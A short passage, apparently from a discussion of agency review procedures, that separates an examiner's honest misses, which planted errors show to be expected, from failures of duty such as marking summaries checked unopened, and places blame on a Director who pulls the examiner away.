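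With this division, an inquiry could tell an honest mistake from a failure of duty. An examiner who misses one omission in a month of careful reading has done nothing wrong, since the agency knew from its planted errors that examiners would miss some. An examiner who marks 50 summaries as checked without opening the files should answer for that. If the Director moves the examiner back to casework to clear a backlog, the Director should answer for the errors missed in the examiner's absence.
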